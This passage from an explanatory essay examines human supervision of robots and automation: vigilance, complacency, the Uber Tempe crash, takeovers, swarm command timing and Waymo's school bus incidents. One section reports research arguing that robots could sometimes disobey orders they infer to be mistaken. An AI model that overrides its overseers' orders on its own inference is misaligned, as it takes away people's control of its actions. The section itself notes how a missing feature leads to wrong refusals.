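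This pattern is hard to apply to the Brisbane searches. Robinson and colleagues did not test an operator driving the robots entirely by hand, so nobody knows whether the person or the robots would have been better alone. The division of work also differed. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. An operator who sends a robot into an unexplored tunnel does one part of the job, and the robot does another by walking there. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative.

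Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues note that even if the AI is more accurate on average, a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very damaging mistakes. An operator who slightly slows down a thousand robot deliveries but prevents one serious injury could easily be worth having, yet an experiment that measures only the average delivery time would show only the delay.

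The low average may partly reflect how researchers designed their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026). A typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and did not tell participants which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any of their conditions. The average g was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

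The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. The average g was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. People may need to find out whether an explanation led to a right answer before they can judge the next one. But none of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

Robot operators often have better opportunities to learn. In DARPA's tunnel contest, for example, the operator found out immediately whether a report had scored. Yet even the two experts in Brisbane had underestimated their robots. After watching the undirected runs, they told Robinson and colleagues that they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who didn't trust the robots had taken over, rolled them over and damaged them.

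Dana Kulić, who co-authored the experiment, has since led an article arguing that human-robot teams depend on a shared, current understanding of what each member can do, according to CSIRO's *Human robot alignment* (2026). Watching a robot work without help seems an easy way for an operator to gain that understanding. Robinson and colleagues did not test whether watching improved the operators' later scores.

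## Why do people miss the failures they are asked to catch?

The operators in Brisbane helped their robots mainly by pointing them towards unexplored ground, which they could do whenever they had a moment. Someone who watches a robot for failures cannot choose the moment. They must notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide whether to step in, and act, all before the harm happens:

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(available)

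A failure at any of the four steps makes the others useless. If an operator gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, they complete all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and even then they may be too late.

Psychologists have studied these steps since the 1940s, mostly with pilots, plant operators and students at simulators. There is less evidence about robots, but it includes a controlled experiment on inspection and a thorough investigation of a death.

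### Long watches

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long people could monitor a radar screen effectively. In his clock test, participants watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour than during it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on this kind of research to argue that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible", because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working, which is another long wait for a rare event. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them log the readings, but Bainbridge observed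 that people can write down numbers without taking them in.

The decline also appears in driving simulators, where people monitoring a partly automated car got worse at spotting hazards over a 40-minute drive. They also reported high workload and stress while monitoring.

The half-hour figure is a rough guide for robots, because it comes from displays on which almost nothing happens. A city street gives an operator plenty to look at, but the operator is waiting for the car to make a mistake, and that may be as rare as a fault in a power station.

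### Relying on a machine that usually works

People also miss failures when they are busy. People who have come to rely on an automated system check it less well, which is called automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

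The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught the failures efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that people who seem complacent are dividing their attention among tasks and giving the least to the tasks that have needed it least. The result need not contradict Mackworth's, since each session lasted only half an hour. An operator who has one robot to watch and frequent breaks might therefore do well. But operators often have other work, as they did in Brisbane.

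Experience offers limited protection against complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Not every experiment finds the effect. In an air traffic control simulation, researchers expected people with a computer aid to be less alert than people without one, and worse at detecting the conflicts the aid missed, but the results did not support this.

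### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people working with a robot show a related effect, social loafing, which is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. They analysed results from 42 students, who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the software could record where each person looked and for how long.

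One group worked alone, while the other saw boards on which a robot arm called Panda had apparently already marked the defects, and had to find any it had missed. The 96 defects were split into four blocks of 24. The marks were perfect in the first three blocks but left out five defects in the last.

People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups searched for about the same time, uncovered about the same amount of each board, and rated their own effort and responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people in the robot group kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. They cite a similar finding from an earlier study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display of the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

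The inspectors were still useful. The robot alone found 19 of the 24 defects in the last block, and a person working alone at the average rate of 80% would also have found about 19. Together, robot and inspector found about 22.3, assuming the inspectors left the robot's correct marks in place. An inspector as attentive as the people working alone would have raised the total to 23.2. Relying on the robot therefore meant missing about one more defect in 24, which might be tolerable for a cheap toy but unacceptable for a pacemaker.

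This result is uncertain for several reasons. Its reported p-value, 0.029, appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The students also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one of which mentioned a robot, so the groups may have differed from the start. Panda only pretended to inspect the boards and worked behind a partition. In an earlier experiment, people who filled gift bags with cotton balls beside a robot showed no loss of performance.

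The effect could be larger in a factory, since the students worked for only about 90 minutes and knew they were in an experiment. Onnasch expects people to lose more motivation during long, routine shifts with little feedback (Brewer Gillham, 2023, *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*). Cymek wants to test this with skilled workers who regularly work with robots.

People may also check a robot's work less carefully when the robot is more reliable. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a 2024 study of people checking other people's work, notes that earlier research found no loafing when the first checker was only moderately reliable. A poor first checker could even make the second try harder.

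### Taking over from behind

An operator who notices a failure still has to work out what went wrong, and one who has only been watching may know too little to do so quickly. This is part of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who passively monitor a system lose awareness and skill, and so respond slowly or wrongly when they take over.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem with software rather than a robot. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. After the program failed, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was happening. How much control people had kept during the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had switched from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

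Memory may explain some of this. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), the psychologist Christopher Wickens describes a "generation effect", in which people remember an action less well if they did not come up with it themselves. When a robot gets stuck in a tunnel, an operator who sent it there probably remembers why, but one who only watched it choose the tunnel may have to reconstruct the reason.

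Awareness also takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system, such as a driver with three seconds to react, doesn't have that time and can act only on minimal information.

Automation can make diagnosis harder by hiding a fault until it is severe. Suppose one of a robot's drive motors is weakening. The controller sends it more power, so the robot keeps going straight and the operator notices nothing. When the controller can't add any more power, the robot suddenly swerves. Bainbridge called this "camouflage", and argued that automatic systems should monitor for unusual corrections and should "fail obviously".

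### The hardest tasks with the least practice

Bainbridge wrote that a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support in doing them. Taking away the easy parts of the job can also make the difficult parts harder, because the easy parts kept the operator practised and informed.

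Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced plant operator who has spent years monitoring may now control the process like an inexperienced one. When experienced operators change a setting, they make very few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot and have to correct repeatedly. Operators who monitor usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

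Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned their skills by operating plants manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Operators could also feel their skills slipping. At one plant she knew of, they would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

An operator who can diagnose a problem and has the skill to fix it must still decide whether to overrule the machine. Bainbridge thought this could be the hardest part of the job. A company may install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, weighing more factors in less time. The operator cannot repeat those calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the operator "has been given an impossible task", because if human judgement was inadequate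 for the decision, it is unclear why the operator's view should prevail.

People who supervise software have a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent's code is correct if it passes its tests.

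*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument supported by other people's studies, mainly of industrial plants and cockpits, and its conclusions apply better to some robots than to others. Bainbridge said that where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the machine should do it automatically. A warehouse robot can often stop and wait while someone investigates. Her argument applies most strongly to robots that are dangerous to stop, such as a drone in the air or a car in fast traffic. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

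### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not assign legal blame.

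The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which a second employee in the car had done until the autumn of 2017. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving.

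The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
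|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down as the car leaves a curve and Herzberg comes into the normal field of view |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that is standing still | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
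| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Begins to steer |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no signal that the pause had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash when the pause ended, the system would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The alert came a fifth of a second before the collision, too late for the operator to respond.

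Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. If the sensors had worked perfectly, Volvo's automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour at impact in the other three.

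The investigators found that Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records showed that her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash, but Vasquez did not see her soon enough.

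The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". That description fits the laboratory evidence only loosely, because the participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment neglected the automation to do other tasks the researchers had given them, whereas Vasquez was breaking a rule against using phones. Uber caught 18 operators violating that rule in the 11 months to February 2018, although its managers seldom checked the recordings from the cameras inside the cars and had no record of reviewing hers. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

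Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Fortune, 2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and received three years of supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

Her lawyers disputed part of the official account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. One of them argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

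The outcome partly fits Elish's warning about operators who absorb the blame for a system's faults, though Vasquez had more control than that description implies. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB's estimate suggests that someone watching the road would not have needed to respond instantly, but it does not show how many people would still be watching on their 74th trip round the same loop.

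### When monitors do better

More automation does not always make operators worse at handling failures. According to what Wickens describes as conventional wisdom, more automation improves routine work and reduces the operator's workload, but it also reduces awareness, so the operator responds worse when the automation fails. In 2010, he and his colleagues reported that a higher degree of automation did not necessarily worsen the response to failure. Jamieson and Skraaning have since challenged the supposed trade-off more directly, arguing that it may be absent in complex, realistic work even if it appears in simple laboratory tasks.

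This challenge matters for robots because so much of the evidence comes from students doing unfamiliar tasks for an hour or two. It doesn't show that monitoring would work in a case like Tempe, where the operator was not looking. But it does suggest that designers can reduce some of the losses, and Wickens points to displays as one way. In an experiment by Kaber and colleagues, people supervised a remote rover whose level of automation changed during the task. Visual and sound cues about the automation improved their performance and reduced their loss of awareness.

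Changing how much the machine does can also keep people involved. In adaptive automation, the system gives tasks to the operator or takes them back as conditions change. Hancock and colleagues cite experiments in which this partly reduced complacency and loss of awareness. Bainbridge had suggested a simpler version, with operators controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

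The evidence on training is mixed. Wickens recommends teaching operators how the automation works and training them to "expect the unexpected". Practice with failures could plausibly help where ordinary practice does not, because people who practise with a reliable machine mostly learn that it is reliable. Simulators can reproduce failures, but Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate faults nobody has thought of. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians.

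*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem bigger, to the field's own remedies, including training, procedures and design. Adding a second operator could also make the problem bigger. After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car, and the NTSB regarded this as a useful extra layer of safety. But in an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people checked the quality of chemical products after someone else had done so. When they saw that the first person made almost no errors, they checked less often over time, and they missed more defects than people who worked alone.

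Uber also began to monitor its operators' attentiveness in real time. Such monitoring is valuable because it is hard to tell from the outside how well someone is watching. An eye-tracking camera would have caught an operator looking at a phone for 26 seconds, but it would probably have missed the problem among the students in Berlin, who searched almost all of every board and still overlooked defects.

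## How can an intervention make a working robot do worse?

Operators can miss a robot's failures when their attention drifts, but even an attentive operator can do harm by changing something the robot was doing correctly. For example, operators' own errors caused many of the failures at the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Supervision helps only when the failures an operator prevents outweigh the harm from such interventions.

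### A break-even calculation

Some invented numbers make the comparison easier to follow. Suppose a robot chooses the wrong action with probability p. The operator fixes a share h of these errors, but also spoils a share f of the robot's correct actions. With the operator, the error rate becomes

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

Supervision reduces errors only if the operator fixes more actions than they spoil:

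p × h > (1 − p) × f

Equivalently, p must be greater than f/(h + f). If the operator fixes 80% of errors and spoils 5% of correct actions, the threshold is 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%.

| Robot's error rate alone | Errors left unfixed, per 1,000 actions | Correct actions spoiled, per 1,000 actions | Error rate with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 45 | 6.5% |
| 5.9% | 12 | 47 | 5.9% |
| 2% | 4 | 49 | 5.3% |

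The operator is equally skilled in all three rows. A better robot makes fewer errors for the operator to fix and takes more correct actions for the operator to spoil, so the operator goes from helping to hindering. A software update could take a robot across the threshold without anyone at the console noticing.

These figures treat all errors as equally bad, which understates the operator's value. Suppose instead that a missed failure does 100 times as much harm as a spoiled action, because the failure injures someone and the spoiled action is an unnecessary stop. The threshold falls to 0.05/(100 × 0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.06%, which is one error in 1,600 actions. If a spoiled action counts as one unit of harm, the robot that errs 2% of the time does 2,000 units of harm per 1,000 actions without the operator and 449 with them. This is the strongest case for keeping an operator, and it probably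 applies to many robots heavy or fast enough to kill.

The case assumes that the operator keeps catching 80% of failures however rare they become, and that spoiled actions do little harm. But people's attention tends to fall when a machine usually works. If the operator catches only 20% of failures, the threshold rises to 0.25% when a missed failure is more harmful than a spoiled action, and to 20% when the two are equally harmful. The second assumption is reasonable if the operator can only stop a robot that is safe when it stands still. If the operator can steer the robot, or tell a stopped car to go, a spoiled action may be as harmful as a missed failure. The threshold then returns to 5.9%, even if the operator still catches 80% of failures.

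Operators can also lower the threshold by spoiling fewer correct actions. If they spoil 0.5% of them instead of 5%, and still fix 80% of errors, the threshold falls from 5.9% to about 0.6%, even if a spoiled action does as much harm as an unfixed error.

### Takeovers of a robot arm

Measuring how often operators spoil correct actions is hard because it requires working out what the robot would have done if left alone. Simulators make this easier. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people familiar with teleoperation to supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, such as picking up an object and putting it in place. Participants could take over at any time with a hand controller.

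To judge the takeovers, the researchers trained separate software to do the tasks well and to estimate how many steps remained before the goal. They then scored each takeover by its progress per step:

progress = (steps remaining at the start − steps remaining at the end) / length of the takeover

A takeover that starts 40 steps from the goal, lasts 10 steps and ends 35 steps from the goal scores 0.5. An expert would score about 1. If it instead ends 43 steps away, the takeover scores −0.3, because the person has moved the arm further from success.

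In the experiment, 83.0% of takeovers scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below zero. In comparisons of single actions, the person's was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. People also acted less efficiently during takeovers than in ordinary demonstrations, which suggests that finishing a movement the robot has started is harder than doing the whole task.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people tended to take over when the robot had stalled. The quality of the robot's next action was almost the same when people intervened as at other moments. Stalling is a sensible cue if the robot is stuck, but it could also lead someone to interrupt a robot that has paused to work out a better route.

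These results don't give a value for f. The robot was still learning, so many of the actions that people replaced were poor, and a finished robot would give them fewer reasons to intervene. The scoring may also unfairly mark down a person who grasped an object from the left when the software rated a grasp from the right more highly. But the participants had used such controls before, and nearly a third of their takeovers still set the task back.

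A badly designed training method can make the damage from an intervention last. *Q-OIL* gives the robot a bonus for steps in which a person took over, to encourage it to explore what the person did. In a small test on a grid, letting this bonus spread back to the moves before each takeover made the robot overvalue the moves that had got it into trouble, and it stopped making progress towards the goal. Restricting the bonus to the takeover steps solved the problem.

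### Early help in four tunnels

Both operators in Brisbane were experts, so their searches could not show how much a less experienced person would help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, using CSIRO's simulator and maps based on DARPA's tunnel contest. Their 27 participants included 11 novices, 11 people who knew some robotics but not this simulator, and five experienced operators.

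Each participant watched a tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint on the map. Everyone saw the same recording of the robot until they placed the waypoint, when the simulation stopped. The researchers later continued the simulation from that point to see how much ground the robot would have covered, and compared this with how much it covered when left alone.

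In three of the tunnels, the designers had arranged for the robot to get stuck in a narrow passage, at a dead end, or near an obstacle after a steep slope. In the remaining one, it kept moving until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, reacting to obvious signs such as the robot stopping or nearing a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot time to recover. One experienced operator thought afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself if they had waited even longer.

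The robot covered more ground after interventions by experienced and intermediate participants than it did alone. After novices' interventions, the area covered was not significantly different (p = 0.13), and some novices reduced it. In the tunnel where the robot kept moving, it did better alone than with human help, and only a few participants spotted its late mistake. This fits the break-even calculation. When the robot is certain to get stuck, even clumsy help has a good chance of improving the result, but when it is working well, a bad intervention can do more harm.

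Where participants sent the robot mattered as well as when. Experienced operators pointed it away from trouble ahead, while novices and intermediates directed it into the narrow passage in the first tunnel without recognising the difficulty. Novices did not seem to know that their help was less useful. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. A company that chose operators by asking whether they felt ready could easily pick the wrong ones.

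These differences are probably less certain than the study makes them look. Its statistical tests seem to treat all 108 trials as independent, although each person contributed four, and the comparison with the robot alone seems to rely on one recorded run per tunnel. Only five participants were experienced operators. Participants could not correct a bad waypoint, as a real operator could, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm of a single poor decision. Most participants, especially novices, said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide for themselves when to intervene.

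### Waiting for a group to settle

Waiting can matter even more with a robot swarm, a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, because even a correct command can do harm if it comes too soon. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) define neglect benevolence as the idea that a system may perform better if the operator waits for some time between commands. They proved that this happens in a class of linear systems, a standard type of mathematical model of how things move, and showed how to calculate the best time for the next command.

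A simplified example with invented numbers shows how waiting can save time. A group of robots starts bunched together, and the operator tells it to spread out into a circle with a radius of 10 metres. Each robot slows down as it approaches its place, covering a tenth of the remaining distance per second. Its distance from the centre after t seconds is therefore

x = 10 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

Just after the robots set off, the operator learns that the circle should have a radius of 6 metres. The table gives the total time until the robots are within 10 centimetres of the new circle and stay there.

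| New command given after | Distance from the centre at that moment | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | 41 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 3.9 metres | 35 seconds |
| 9.2 seconds | 6 metres | 9 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 8.6 metres | 53 seconds |

If the operator corrects the mistake immediately, the robots approach the 6-metre circle slowly. If the operator waits, the robots keep heading for 10 metres and pass through 6 metres at a good speed, and the operator can stop them there. Waiting too long is worse than correcting the mistake immediately. The effect comes from the rule that slows the robots near their target, and a designer could remove the effect here by having them drive at full speed until they arrive. That may be harder in a real swarm, where each robot's movement also depends on its neighbours.

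Few operators could calculate the best moment to give a new command in their heads. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) compared participants' timing with the calculated optimum when they redirected a robot swarm from one shape to another. Participants learned to come close to the optimum, and displays that showed the robots' state of agreement could help them, but they almost always gave the command too early.

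An earlier experiment measured what happens when people have to wait. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around an open area to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. When the operator gave a new heading, each robot misjudged the direction slightly. The robots corrected these errors by repeatedly averaging their headings with their neighbours'. Every new command introduced new errors, so the averaging had to start again.

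Each person did the task without delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Average number of commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With the delay, people waited to see the effect of each command before giving another, and connectivity, a measure of how well the robots are linked to one another, improved. Walker and colleagues regard this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The result supports the idea that frequent commands break up a swarm, but people found fewer targets with the delay, so the better connectivity did not make up for working from outdated information. A more direct test would be to have some operators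 wait even when there was no delay.

Designers usually worry about too little intervention. Neglect tolerance, the length of time a robot can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, is based on the assumption that performance gets worse without attention. An interface built on that assumption might prompt the operator of a swarm to step in just when they should leave the swarm alone.

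### Orders as evidence

The swarm carries out every command, however badly timed. A robot could instead treat a command as evidence of what the operator wants, and sometimes disobey it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out mathematically when this would be better than following orders.

In their model, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to follow the order. Both want the same result, but only the person knows exactly what they value. The person also makes mistakes, and orders an action a with a probability proportional to

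exp(Q(a)/β)

Here Q(a) is the action's value to the person, and β measures how erratic their orders are. The person always orders the best action when β is close to zero and orders at random when β is very large.

Suppose one of two actions is worth 2 points more than the other, and β is 2. The person orders the better action 73% of the time, so a robot that always obeys is right 73% of the time. A robot that faces the same choice often enough can learn which action the person usually orders and take it every time. Its average gain over obedience, which Milli and colleagues call the autonomy advantage, approaches 0.27 × 2, or 0.54 points per choice.

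The robot can also learn from one situation what the person would want in another, because in the model an action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as the length of a journey and the noise it makes. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot making the best use of past orders never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better unless the person always gives the best order. The gain is eventually larger with a more erratic person, but it takes longer to appear because each order is less informative.

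The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose a hospital robot can take a short, medium or long route, and its model considers only length. An operator who wanted quick journeys would order the short route, and one who wanted slow journeys would order the long one. No preference about length makes the medium route the single best choice. If the operator orders it because it avoids a ward where patients are asleep, the robot will treat a good order as a mistake.

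In simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Unnecessary features did less damage. They made the robot more obedient, but it still ended up with the full advantage over one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure to include too many features rather than too few.

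They also propose a test for missing features, using a robot that infers the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. When it has seen only one order, such a robot should nearly always agree with it, because some set of preferences will usually explain a single order. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order but also calculates whether it would have agreed with each one, judging from that order alone. If it would have refused more than a few, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

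Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience for now. Even this conclusion relies on a simulated person whose mistakes are random. But the novices in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study mostly made the same mistake of stepping in too early, and a robot that learned from them might conclude that they wanted to be consulted at every pause. The theory also doesn't justify removing the operator, because the robot needs the operator's orders to learn what to do.

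### The school bus in Austin

The robot in this theory may be wrong about what the person wants, but it knows what situation it is in. A driverless car often asks for help for the opposite reason. For example, it knows that it should stop for a school bus that is loading children, but not whether the bus ahead is loading any. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, asked a remote operator this question, and the operator gave the wrong answer.

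According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

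Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a request: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but nobody crashed.

The car acted correctly at first and made its mistake just after the operator answered. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and nobody can be sure what the car would have done without an answer. If it would have waited until the bus retracted its stop arms, the intervention turned a correct action into an illegal and dangerous one.

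Even a very reliable operator leaves considerable risk in such a case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the car's own sensors make it 90% likely that the signals are active, and that operators answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the operator answers "no", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

A car that accepted the answer would drive past a loading bus about one in every three times it got that reply. Wrongly telling the car to wait wastes a minute, but wrongly telling it to pass could kill a child. The ratio of harms that favoured the operator in the break-even calculation counts against them here, because their wrong answer leads to the more dangerous mistake.

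But Waymo's cars also make mistakes, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the car alone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped or slowed for a school bus and then driven on too soon. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars were programmed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software update changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, some wrongly classified themselves as blocking the bus and moved off. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions.

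An operator who was already watching could have prevented those violations by telling the cars to stay where they were, but one who only answers questions might never have had the chance.

Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025, before the incident on East Oltorf Street. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools had recorded six more. Waymo told reporters that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*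 (2026). NHTSA has not yet established what caused the incidents after the fix, so it is unclear how many followed an operator's wrong answer and how many were the car's own mistakes.

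## How many robots can one person supervise?

An operator's answer has to be right and arrive in time. Operators can usually respond immediately when they supervise one robot, but with forty they may be busy when the next one needs help. Engineers call the number of robots one operator can handle at the same time the fan-out. Companies want a high fan-out because a car that needs its own remote operator doesn't save on wages. A simple formula gives an upper limit, but an operator working at that limit has no spare time when several robots need help simultaneously.

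### Nine minutes alone, one minute of help

The formula uses two times. Neglect time, NT, is a robot's neglect tolerance, the time it can be left alone. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator then needs to get it working well enough to leave again. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, give the principle that connects them. An operator cannot spend longer on the other robots than any one robot can manage alone. With n robots, a round of the others takes (n − 1) × IT, so

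(n − 1) × IT ≤ NT

The largest n that satisfies this is the fan-out, in the form that the computer scientist Dan Olsen proposed:

FO = 1 + NT/IT

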